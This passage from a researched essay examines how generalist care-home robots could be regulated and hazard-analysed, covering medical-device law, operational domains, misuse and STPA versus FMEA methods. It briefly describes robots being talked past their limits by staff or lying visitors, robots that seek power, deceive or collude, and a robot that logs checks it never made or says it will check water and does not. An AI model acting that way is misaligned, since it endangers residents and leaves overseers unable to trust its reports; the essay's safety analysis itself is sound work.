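Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the robot should measure its own confidence and hand control to the surgeon when that confidence is low. This helps only if confidence is low when the model is wrong, and a model that has mistaken one duct for another may still report high confidence. It also leaves the surgeon with the hardest part of the operation, possibly with little warning. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article by clinicians and engineers mainly in London, predicts that surgeons will move towards supervision and coordination. It warns that specialist skills may decline, and that a team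 may no longer be sure who is in charge once a model makes some of the decisions. A surgeon who has not removed a gallbladder by hand for two years is a weaker safeguard than the manufacturer assumed in its risk file.

There is also a financial reason to give each operation less supervision. Schmidgall and colleagues list one surgeon supervising several operations at once as a possible benefit of autonomy, and they note that close oversight cancels some of the gains. A manufacturer could specify the number of robots per surgeon in the intended use and test whether surgeons catch errors at that ratio. Otherwise, a robot would get the same "supervised" rating on the FDA's grid whether its surgeon was watching one patient or six.

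Surgery therefore supports the case for limited use mainly for tasks that someone can name, test on realistic subjects and compare with human performance. Running a bath could meet those conditions with some effort. Supervision is much harder to transfer to a care home, because a hospital already has a surgeon in the room, while a care home buys a robot largely so that its staff don't have to be present.

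## Can an open-ended intended use be written down?

"Helping the residents" of a care home is much harder to specify as a robot's intended use than removing a gallbladder.

According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, the intended use affects whether a product is a medical device, which risk class it belongs to and what evidence the manufacturer must supply. The hazard analysis also depends on the intended use. For a robot intended to fill baths, the manufacturer studies hot water, taps and wet floors, and tests the robot on baths. If the stated use is "assisting residents", the manufacturer also has to consider choking, medicines, stairs and quarrels between residents, and bath tests alone would not be enough.

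Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, distinguish two statements that a manufacturer writes for the FDA: the intended use, which gives the product's general purpose, and the indications for use, which give the particular conditions, patients and settings. A robot maker could write the intended use in a sentence, but the indications for use are much harder to write if the robot is sold as having no fixed list of tasks.

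Generative AI can give even a narrow product a medical function that its maker never intended. The FDA's example is an app that reports known interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency generally does not regulate such apps because the risk is low. But a poorly controlled generative version might tell the patient to take a different combination, which is treatment advice. A talking robot could give such advice in any conversation.

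### What counts as intent in American law

In the United States, 21 CFR 801.4 (*Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. A regulator doesn't have to take the company's word for this intent and can infer it from evidence such as labels, advertising, spoken claims, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The FDA added design to the rule in 2021, as a marked-up comparison by the law firm King & Spalding shows.

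A company's knowledge of how its product is actually used can also count. But if the FDA has already authorised a device or exempted it from notification, the manufacturer doesn't acquire a new intended use merely by knowing that health care providers use the device for something else. As worded, this protection doesn't cover a robot that was never a medical device, so a company that learns that care homes are lifting patients with its "general purpose" robot may be in a weaker position than a pump maker that learns of an off-label use.

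American law also has a category for general-purpose articles, such as laboratory equipment. The eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* exempts their makers from registering with the FDA if trained people generally know the articles' uses and the maker does not label or promote them for medical uses. Laboratory equipment becomes a Class I device once its maker promotes it for a specific medical use, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General purpose laboratory equipment labeled or promoted for a specific medical use*. A generalist robot fits this category badly. Its maker can easily avoid medical promotion, but its uses are not generally known, because it can take on a new task from a one-sentence instruction.

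### Purpose and function in European law

Under European law, the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation define a device's intended purpose. The leading case, Brain Products (C-219/11), concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Its Dutch maker, BioSemi, sold it to researchers who study cognition. A competitor argued that it was a medical device and needed a CE mark. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) reports that the Court of Justice disagreed because BioSemi did not intend the system for a medical purpose. ActiveTwo was therefore not a medical device, even though a hospital could presumably have used it to record a patient's brain activity.

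The Court returned to the question in Snitem (C-329/16, *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*). The software compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering, and warned of dangerous combinations and excessive doses. The Court held that this function made it a medical device even though it had no contact with the patient's body. Use in a hospital did not by itself make software a medical device, and the law did not cover software that only stored or transmitted records. If a product combined medical and other modules, only the medical ones needed a CE mark, and European Commission guidelines cited by the Court made the manufacturer responsible for identifying the boundary between them.

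That boundary is hard to draw inside a vision-language-action model. Prescribing software can have one module for drug interactions and another for printing, but the robot may use the same model to handle the towel, the bath and the question about a rash. In that case, the manufacturer has no separate medical module to certify.

In July 2026 the Court added a second condition in Diagramm Halbach (C-427/24), a case about blank patient wristbands. A product must have a stated medical purpose and also be objectively capable of a medical function, according to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026). The wristbands did not meet the second condition because they only identified people, which a name badge could also do, even though their advertising cited many statistics on medication errors. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* notes that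 their status at the point of sale did not change because medical details could be printed on them later. A robot that learns its tasks after delivery is similar in that respect, though Sidley warns against concluding much about later customisation from this case.

### Lifting a patient without a medical device

A powered patient lift is a medical device in the United States, and the FDA's description of the category mentions moving someone from a bed to a bath. European law also treats products meant to compensate for an injury or disability as medical devices, which fits a hoist for someone who can't stand. But a humanoid that a company sells as a general-purpose helper, with no medical claim, can lift the same person out of bed without being a medical device.

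Dropping the medical wording would not take the hoist outside medical device law. Osborne Clarke notes that a manufacturer cannot avoid the law this way if the product is a true medical device. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, similarly argued in Brain Products that a product that is by its nature solely for medical use is a medical device whatever its maker calls it (William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*). That argument fits a hoist because it has hardly any other use, but it does not apply to a humanoid with thousands of uses.

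Calling a robot "general purpose" won't always keep it outside medical device rules. A video of the robot lifting an old man would be sales material about its use, and in America padded forearms and a sales team that visits only care homes could be evidence of intent. The label is therefore safest for a company that sells to everyone, and such a company is likely to know the least about frail people. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers of health software already avoid explicit medical claims to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, and that consumers may not realise the agency hasn't reviewed the product. Machinery rules would still cover the robot, but they don't require clinical evidence that it can safely lift a person with brittle bones.

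### The Mosaic petition

A dispute over radiology software raises the same problem one step earlier, with the model. On 12 August 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies petitioned the FDA to say when a vision-language model that analyses medical images is a medical device. Mosaic is the technology division of Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the United States. Some developers sell such models on the understanding that the hospital will fine-tune them (train them further) on its own scans, which leaves open whether the model is a device when the developer sells it or only a component of something the hospital finishes.

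Mosaic argues that a model designed, trained and marketed for diagnosis already meets the legal definition of a medical device, whatever the customer does to it later, and that the exemption for the practice of medicine does not protect a company that sells such models commercially (AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*). Otherwise a developer could avoid review by leaving the last training step to the customer. RT Medical, relying on trade press reports, adds that Mosaic also complains that several developers disclaim responsibility in their contracts, which leaves radiologists to judge whether the model is fit for use.

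Existing rules and FDA statements support the opposite view. Component makers are exempt from registration if they would not otherwise have to register, and so are licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for their own practice. The FDA wrote in 2024 that foundation models are generally not intended for use as medical devices. Eglovitch reports that the agency's discussion paper, published six days after the petition, favours assessing the finished device. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves. RT Medical notes that if Mosaic is right, many models already in hospitals are out of compliance. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, because he thinks neither regulating them as devices nor leaving them unregulated is suitable (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for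 clinical AI models*).

Mosaic has the better argument about models that their developers advertise for reading scans, because advertising is direct evidence of intent and remains so after further training. Mosaic also has a commercial interest, since one of its units makes a chest X-ray model with an FDA breakthrough designation (Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*) and would benefit if competitors had to go through FDA review too.

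The FDA had apparently not answered by early December 2026. It has 180 days to give a first response, which may be only tentative, so the question could easily stay open past February 2027. A ruling for Mosaic would matter to robot makers mainly if they bought a model that its developer had trained and advertised for moving patients. A model advertised for any robot and any task would probably remain a component.

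### Writing an operational domain

Engineers have a more practical answer than the lawyers. An operational domain is a written set of limits on place, task, people and conditions within which a robot is meant to work. The idea is familiar from self-driving cars, whose developers may restrict them to certain streets, speeds and weather. For the care home robot, a first draft could look like this:

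| | Inside the domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Bedrooms, corridors, and bathrooms with a working mixing valve, in one named building | Kitchen, medicine room, stairs, outdoors |
| Tasks | Filling and draining baths at 36 to 40 degrees; fetching and carrying; calling staff | Lifting, steadying or washing anyone; health advice |
| People | Staff, and residents whom a nurse has enrolled | Instructions from visitors or children |
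| Objects | Towels, clothes, newspapers, glasses, pens and similar items up to 2 kilograms | Medicines, hot drinks, blades, cleaning products |
| Conditions | Lights on, thermometer and network working, a carer within two minutes' reach | Fire alarm, power cut, water on the corridor floor |

The draft also needs a rule for what the robot does when it leaves the domain. It should stop, put down whatever it is carrying, explain why it stopped and call a carer. A regulator or care home that authorised robots by task and site could attach its permission to a document like this.

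As the table shows, the manufacturer can limit what the robot does, where and with what, without listing every sentence a resident might say. Three requests show how well the draft works.

A resident asks the robot for a "toasty" bath. The place and the task both fit the draft intended use, and "toasty" can be defined as at most 40 degrees. But the draft doesn't cover who watches a full bath. If the robot leaves to fetch a towel, a confused resident could climb in alone and drown. The manufacturer could require a carer to confirm before the taps open, or make the robot stay until a carer arrives. Both would take up time that the operator hoped to save.

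Next, a resident asks for her insulin. Fetching an insulin pen is physically easier than running a bath, but the domain excludes medicines, so the robot should decline and call a carer. However, the resident may well say "bring me my pen from the fridge", and pens are on the permitted list. The robot then has to infer from the mention of the fridge that she means her insulin pen.

The manufacturer could permit the errand, which would save the carers many trips. Under the reasoning in Snitem, carrying the pen is probably no more medical than transmitting a record. But if the resident also asks, "Am I due a dose?" and the robot answers from her records, it is using patient data to guide treatment, much as the prescribing software did. The domain would therefore have to allow the robot to deliver the pen but not to answer that question.

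Finally, suppose the robot finds a resident on the floor at three in the morning, asking for help getting up. Lifting is excluded because pulling up someone with a broken hip can make the injury worse. But the robot should still call staff, stay nearby, keep talking to the resident and turn off any running taps. The manufacturer has to design and test this behaviour even though no customer would list it as a task. The manufacturer also has to consider what happens if the resident grabs the robot's arm and pulls, whatever physical contact the document allows.

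### Misuse when people can ask for anything

An analyst can go through a pump's limited set of buttons and ask which ones a tired nurse might press by mistake. A robot that takes spoken requests has no such limited set of inputs. Its manufacturer would be misreading the rule on foreseeable misuse if it claimed to be responsible for no requests because it can't foresee particular ones. If the brochure invites residents to "just ask", a request to be lifted is highly foreseeable. It may not be misuse in the ordinary sense, since the resident is doing what the company told her to do.

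The manufacturer can foresee why people will go outside the limits. Some will extend a permitted task ("now help me in"), and some will turn to the robot because no carer has come. Others will overestimate what it knows and ask whether a rash is serious. Staff are a separate problem. A night carer looking after forty residents may tell the robot to hand out the evening tablets, and she will know which wording gets it to comply. A visiting grandson may ask it to race him down the stairs for fun.

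A pilot can show how complete such a list is. The manufacturer records real requests, sorts them into kinds and counts the kinds that have appeared only once. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next request will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total requests

Suppose a pilot records 20,000 requests and 60 kinds of request appear only once. About 0.3% of further requests would be of a kind nobody has analysed. If each of the 1,000 robots received 50 requests a day, that would be about 150 such requests on the first day. Most would be harmless. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst sorts the requests, and it holds only if the pilot's residents resemble later ones. Still, unlike a brainstorming meeting, it gives the manufacturer a basis for deciding whether to continue the pilot.

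### Limits in the manual and limits in the robot

A limit in the manual, such as "do not use this robot to carry medicines", works only if the user has read it, remembers it and agrees with it. The resident has probably never seen the manual. ISO 14971 ranks information for users last among risk controls for reasons like this.

The manufacturer can also put the limit in the model's standing instructions, which apply to every conversation, but the model still has to recognise the medicine and keep to the limit when a resident tries to persuade it otherwise. A limit enforced outside the model, such as a lock on the medicine room or a conventional controller that can stop the robot at the kitchen door, doesn't depend on the model resisting persuasion. How far such controls can go when the model chooses the movements is a separate engineering problem, but the way the manufacturer words the domain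 affects it. "No medicines" requires the robot to tell a tablet from a mint, while "nothing from the fridge or the medicine room" only requires it to detect its location. The location rule also blocks yoghurt and misses tablets on a bedside table, so the manufacturer may need both rules.

Enforced limits can also help with the legal question. If a product's design is evidence of its intended use, arms that cannot exert enough force to lift a person are good evidence that the company did not intend the robot to lift patients. A sentence in the manual ruling out patient lifts is weaker evidence when the arms can lift 80 kilograms.

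### Evidence that the robot stays inside

According to the FDA's 2024 paper, manufacturers will have to demonstrate the bounds of a generative device's use as well as state them clearly. Before sale, a robot maker could test the robot with requests on both sides of each limit, varying the wording, holding long conversations, and having actors plead or get angry. The maker should report both how often the robot accepts requests outside the domain and how often it refuses requests inside it, because it is easy to improve one rate by making the other worse.

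The first rate has to be very low. If 1% of the fleet's 50,000 daily requests fall outside the domain and the robots wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 of those, the fleet will wrongly accept one about every two days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 independent out-of-domain requests like those residents make, with no wrong acceptances.

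Once the robot is in use, its log is poor evidence by itself because it shows only the limits that the model detected. If the model misidentifies an insulin pen as a ballpoint, the log will record a successful delivery of a pen. The operator needs records that don't depend on the model, such as medicine counts and data from door sensors and location beacons, and someone to compare them with a sample of the requests that the robot accepted. The operator should also ask carers about workarounds, preferably through someone who isn't their manager. If the fridge door opened eleven times overnight while no carer was on the corridor, and the log shows no errands to the fridge, the robot may be working outside its domain without detecting it.

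## Can the hazards be found in advance?

A robot can hurt someone even inside its operational domain, so the manufacturer has to search that domain for hazards. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to identify only known and foreseeable hazards, both in normal use and when something breaks. Unlike pump makers, who can draw on decades of accident reports, makers of generalist robots have very few, so they depend much more on methods for foreseeing hazards.

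### How device makers look for hazards

The simplest method is a list of questions like the one in ISO/TR 24971, which includes whether the device touches the patient and whether it delivers energy. A hazard table adds worked examples, each tracing a hazard through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation and a harm. Both methods draw on experience with older devices, so they depend on the new device being similar.

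In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst splits the device into components, asks how each could fail and traces the effect up to the patient. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the analyst also scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplies the scores to rank the failures. The analyst has to assume that every part has a correct behaviour from which it can depart. The analyst also considers one cause at a time, and so can miss two small faults that are dangerous only together.

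To build a fault tree, the analyst writes an accident, such as "resident scalded", at the top and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR. A scald needs water that is too hot AND a resident in it, and the water may be too hot because the valve has stuck OR because a plumber set it wrongly. This method handles combinations of causes well, but the analyst has to think of the accident first.

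FMEA and fault trees both break an accident into pieces, analyze the pieces separately, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out in *STPA Handbook* (2018) that this works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and have no feedback loops between them. A robot foundation model works in such a loop. It also has no specification of the right movement for every scene, which makes it hard to say when the model has failed.

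Hospitals have faced a milder version of this problem. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a report by American medical physicists, who found that radiotherapy errors came more often from workflow than from equipment or software. Hospital teams therefore apply FMEA to the steps of a treatment as well as to the parts of a machine. A robot maker could likewise apply it to the steps of running a bath.

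### The ISO guidance on machine learning

ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning, without adding new requirements. Much of it builds on AAMI TIR 34971, a 2023 report from an American association for medical instrumentation that was previously the closest thing to agreed guidance. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification organisation, describes a table of 15 example hazards as the most useful part of ISO/TS 24971-2. The table covers data quality, overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to cope with new data), bias, data storage, overtrust and several other topics. The specification also includes a catalogue of questions, not intended as a checklist, and a scale of autonomy from Level 0 (manual support)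 to Level 5 (full autonomy with continuous learning).

Some of these hazards transfer easily to the care home. Overtrust, for example, could mean that a carer stops checking the water because the robot has been right for six months. Bias could mean that a robot trained mostly on young adults pulls a towel away before a ninety-year-old has let go of it.

But the guidance's published scope excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The August 2025 draft, ISO's *Medical devices*, covered machine learning without this exclusion. ISO added it in the second draft, which went to a vote in February (ISO, 2026).

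NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky". A large language model is a machine learning model by the document's own definitions, so on a strict reading the scope contradicts itself. The exclusion is especially unclear for hybrids, such as a language model that can only choose between a few fixed categories, or a foundation model that classifies scans. Aidoc's scan software could be one of these. Manufacturers of such devices have to decide whether the exclusion applies and justify the decision in their risk files.

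Vision-language-action models more clearly fall outside the guidance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes robots of this kind as combining language models with vision-language models. Two widely used models, π0.5 and GR00T, also generate movements by denoising, which means starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, as many image generators do. A manufacturer might argue that "generative AI" doesn't cover arm movements, but the language model alone would trigger the exclusion.

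The care home robot is probably not a medical device, so its maker can borrow freely from the table, but it can't cite the document as evidence that it has covered the hazards of its model. NSF adds that the guidance assumes a model with a limited set of outputs, limited variation in its inputs and a definable right answer. The robot meets none of these assumptions, because it has to interpret requests like "make it toasty" in forty different bathrooms.

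### Can anyone list the semantic hazards?

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, offer a taxonomy for the robots that the ISO guidance leaves out. It has three groups:

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation. Some are physical, such as a collision or a fall. Others are semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and mean, such as peanuts served to someone with an allergy or a blanket left on a heater.
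- **Misalignment** covers behaviour that people would not want, even though the request was innocent. The robot's plan may be bad, or it may carry out a good plan badly and crush the bag of crisps it was fetching. The plan and the movement can also disagree, as when a robot announces that it will check the water and then doesn't.
- **Adversarial actors** misuse the robot or attack it. They range from a user who tests its limits for fun to an attacker who edits a warning sign out of the camera image.

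The second group also includes robots that seek power, deceive people or collude with one another. Hot water is a much more pressing concern in a care home, but a robot that logs temperature checks it never made would be a serious problem for any analyst who relied on the log.

Sinha and colleagues write that "enumerating the long tail of semantic constraints is infeasible". They don't prove this, but simple arithmetic supports it. A care home with 500 kinds of object would have about 125,000 pairs and 20.7 million sets of three, more than anyone could review. Many combinations are also dangerous only for residents with a particular illness.

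However, a bath can kill someone in far fewer ways, including scalding, drowning, falls, poisoning and electrocution. An analyst can work backwards from these harms, as in a fault tree, and write rules for whole classes of object. "No mains appliances in the bathroom" covers radios, hairdryers and heaters, as well as appliances that nobody has invented yet. The operational domain also excludes many objects. Sinha and colleagues are right that nobody can list every rule, but ISO 14971 never required such a list, so this is less damaging to the device process than it sounds.

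Working with classes only helps if the robot can recognise that an object belongs to the class. A rule about hot objects is no use if the robot can't tell that a wheat bag has just come out of the microwave. Slow harms are also easy to miss. Over six months, a resident whose robot fetches everything may lose the strength to walk, without any accident that an analyst could put at the top of a fault tree.

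### The bath in a hazard table

The table below applies this to the "toasty" bath. "Conventional analysis" means applying the standard questions, an FMEA and a fault tree to the robot and the bathroom.

| Hazard | How the resident is exposed | Harm | Control | Found by conventional analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | The mixing valve sticks and the bath fills at 55 degrees | Scald | A second, independent temperature cut-off | Yes |
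| Moving arm | The wrist camera freezes while the robot reaches past her | Bruise, fracture or fall | Stop the arm when the image is out of date; limit its force | Yes |
| Hot water | The model takes "toasty" to mean 50 degrees, in a bathroom with no valve | Scald | Fit a valve; cap the temperature the robot can request | Partly |
| Deep water | The robot fills the bath correctly and goes for a towel, and she climbs in alone | Drowning | Open the taps only when a carer is present | Partly |
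| Hot water | A visitor tells the robot that the nurse has approved a hotter bath | Scald | Let only enrolled staff change the limit | Partly |
| Warmth | She wears a fentanyl patch, and a warm bath speeds up absorption of the drug | Her breathing slows or stops | A nurse sets each resident's limits from her medication record | Only if the team includes a nurse or pharmacist |

"Partly" means the analyst would probably find the accident but not what leads to it. A fault tree for scalding would stop at "robot requests water that is too hot", because no broken part causes the request. An FMEA could list "model gives wrong temperature" as a failure, but it couldn't show which words or which residents cause it. The standard questions about misuse might well prompt someone to think of the drowning or the lying visitor, depending on who takes part in the analysis.

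In the fentanyl case, nothing fails. The temperature is within the permitted range, and the robot does what the resident asked. A robotics engineer can't be expected to know about the patch, but many nurses would. The second draft of the ISO guidance recommends that the risk team include people who know the clinical workflow, which is good advice even for manufacturers the guidance doesn't cover.

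### Black and frozen cameras

The camera row is a good example of conventional failure analysis working on a foundation model. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han et al., 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T, mainly on a simulated robot arm that moves objects from one place to another, with one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The study blacked out one camera or froze its picture, either at the start of the task or after the gripper had closed. It also compared versions of each model with and without proprioception (information about the position of the robot's own arm and gripper).

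The next table gives the results for π0.5 with proprioception when the wrist camera failed at the start, with 150 attempts per condition.

| Measure | Normal camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Attempts that moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Time steps with unintended contact | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
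| Attempts with sustained force above 100 newtons | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Attempts in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A black camera image and a frozen one both ruin the task, but the frozen one is far more dangerous. This is probably because a frozen image still looks valid, so the model keeps correcting its movements against an outdated scene, whereas a black image contains no scene to act on. When the wrist camera freezes, the commands almost match the normal ones for the first 20 time steps, or about one second, so a carer watching the robot would see nothing wrong at first. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the commands have almost nothing in common with the normal ones.

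When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, objects were dropped more often with a black image than with a frozen one. With proprioception, the difference was small. π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts (six drops) with a black image and 2.0% (three drops) with a frozen one. Without proprioception, blackouts raised the drop rate to 28.7% for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a real arm that put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 with proprioception succeeded every time with working cameras, nine times with the scene camera black, five times with it frozen, and never with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which a tester who counted only successes would have missed. In simulation, freezing drove joints towards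 their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm. The experiment also used tabletop tasks, with no frail person in the robot's path.

FMEA suits this problem because a camera has a specification, engineers know how it fails, and they can cause each failure on purpose. A conventional controller can also detect a frozen picture, since a live camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice. But an analyst could not have worked out the effects of each failure without testing the model. A frozen camera is worse for this model than a dead one, which is not something a data sheet would include, and an FMEA with a single row for "camera fails" would have hidden the difference.

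The same applies to remedies, which can introduce new risks. When the researchers replaced a black scene image with an average of normal ones, π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts that disturbed other objects doubled from 6.7% to 13.3%.

### Unsafe actions instead of failed parts

STPA, which grew out of Leveson's work, suits the rows in which nothing breaks. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA's five steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, look for unsafe control actions, work out why each might occur, and write requirements to prevent them. In the care home, the controllers include the robot's model, the carer, the nurse who sets the limits and the resident.

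Sulaman and colleagues list four ways an action can be unsafe: it is missing when needed, it is wrong for the circumstances, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The table applies these to three of the robot's actions.

| Action | Missing | Wrong in the circumstances | Too early or too late | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run hot water | The bath is cold, so the resident turns on the hot tap herself | The robot adds hot water while she is sitting under the tap | The hot water goes in before the cold, and she steps in between | The tap runs on and floods the floor |
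| Say that the bath is ready | She gets tired of waiting and climbs in | The robot has measured only the cooler end | It speaks before the carer arrives | She hears "ready" but not "wait for your carer" |
| Stay beside the bath | The robot leaves for a towel | It blocks the carer's way to her | It returns after she has climbed in | It leaves when the carer answers the call, not when she arrives |

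Most of these hazards are missing from the first table. The hazard in the last cell is especially plausible, because the robot, the carer and the call system all work as intended and the resident is still alone with a full bath. STPA also examines the "toasty" problem in more depth than the fault tree did, because the analyst has to ask why the robot would request 50 degrees. Possible answers are that it gets no feedback about whether this resident can feel heat, or that it has no record of which bathrooms have valves, and each answer leads to a requirement.

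The older methods handle other hazards better than these two. In STPA, the frozen camera appears only as one possible cause of a badly timed movement, and an analyst could easily fail to distinguish a frozen image from a black one. The fentanyl patch belongs under "wrong in the circumstances", but someone has to know about the hazard already to list it there.

A study of MammoBot, a real care robot, had similar results. The robot uses two arms to support patients who can't hold the position needed for a breast X-ray, while the radiographer keeps away from the radiation. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) went through eight stages of the procedure with radiographers, engineers and lawyers. At each stage they asked what would happen if an action were missing, unprompted, early, late or wrong in value, and then used STPA to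 study mistakes by the patient and the radiographer. Many hazards came from bad timing or from someone misreading the robot's state, not from failed parts. The team tightened its existing requirements and added eight new ones, such as a pause after each change of posture before the robot may plan its next movement. They analysed a planned procedure rather than a robot in clinical use, so nobody yet knows which hazards they missed.

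Researchers disagree about how much STPA adds. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost, but Leveson created the method. Participants in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) were 12% more effective with STPA than with FMEA and 21% more than with fault trees, but took 22 and 28 minutes longer. Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* reaches the most believable conclusion, that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. The bath is an example, and a manufacturer should use both methods.

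STPA is harder to apply to trained models. An analyst can read the requirements for ordinary software to see what the controller assumes about the world, but can't read a neural network's assumptions in the same way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version that also analyses how developers build and train the model. The extended version found hazards that plain STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complex.

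Analysts also have to repeat the hazard analysis for every task, as *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) notes of a robot that helps patients recover. MammoBot has only one purpose, but a robot with 40 approved tasks would need 40 analyses before anyone looked at how the tasks interact. If a robot has no list of tasks, analysts have no starting point.

### How to tell whether the list is good enough

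Within a written domain, a manufacturer can cover the classes of hazard, though it can't list every hazard, by checking that somebody has considered each serious injury, each part, each control action and each person who gives the robot instructions. A full table of these proves little by itself, because it is only as complete as the diagram it is based on. If the diagram leaves out visitors, the table can leave them out too, even when every cell is filled.

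One check is to have two teams analyse the same task separately and compare their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by catching, marking and catching again:

total hazards ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50, and the teams have found 46 different hazards between them, so about four are probably missing. The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same hazards. If neither has a pharmacist, for example, both will miss the fentanyl patch, and the overlap between their lists will make the search look more complete than it is.

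The manufacturer can also test the list against accidents that the analysts don't know about. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which only STPA found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. For the bath, someone could collect 60 accidents from inquests and care home records, keep them from the team, and check whether each one fits a class in the team's table. If all 60 fit, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the classes cover at least about 95% of accidents like these. But human carers were running those baths, so the records don't include accidents that only a robot would cause. For those, the manufacturer needs near misses from a supervised pilot. It should decide beforehand how many near misses outside the existing classes would make it reopen the analysis.

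Finally, a row in the table doesn't mean that its control works for the whole class, so testers should try cases in the class that the analysts didn't list. For "hot water", they could ask the robot to fill a hot-water bottle or bring a bowl for soaking feet. If the only control is a valve on the bath taps, it may not prevent a scald from either.

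## Can the remaining risk be measured and accepted?

A manufacturer that has listed the hazards and chosen controls still has to estimate the risk that remains and decide whether it is acceptable. For a hot bath, the estimate is simple on paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot leaves dangerously hot water for a resident in 1 of every 10,000 baths (P1). Suppose also that 1 in 100 of those baths scalds someone (P2), because the resident usually notices the heat or a carer steps in. The probability of a scald is then

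P = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 baths

If each of the 1,000 robots runs 4 baths a day, the fleet runs 1.46 million baths a year and scalds about 1.5 residents.

If P1 is really 1 in 1,000, the number rises to about 15. An error in P2 is harder to spot, because P2 applies only to overheated baths. Suppose 1 resident in 10 can't feel heat well and is scalded in 1 of every 10 overheated baths, while the other residents always notice in time. Averaged over all residents, P2 is 1 in 100. But the residents who can't feel heat well may also ask for hotter water. If they get half of the overheated baths, the true P2 is 1 in 20, and the fleet scalds about 7 people a year, all from this group.

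### The probability that software fails

For a mixing valve, the manufacturer can estimate P1 from the failure records of thousands of similar valves. Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate. A conventional program with a bug gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same input, so the number of failures depends on how often that input occurs. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* therefore tells analysts to look for faults that could cause harm, and to judge most of these risks by severity alone. Severity is little help with a generalist robot, because a heavy arm near a ninety-year-old could cause a fatal fall during almost any task. Delivering a towel would get the same rating as running a bath.

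The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure wherever a failure could lead to a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes a participant in the standards work who says the assumption was only for sorting software into safety classes, which determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software. A 2015 amendment made this limit explicit, so manufacturers may use realistic probabilities when they estimate risk.

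The institute suggests that careful developers can assume a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 per use case for new software if their tests run nearly all of the relevant code. That condition is a weak test of a neural network, because a robot may run almost all of the network's code while filling a single bath.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, with its 2015 amendment, is still current. The second edition remains a draft, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a guide updated in late October, and the Johner Institute thinks publication may slip to 2029. The July working draft's guidance on AI is in an annex with no mandatory requirements.

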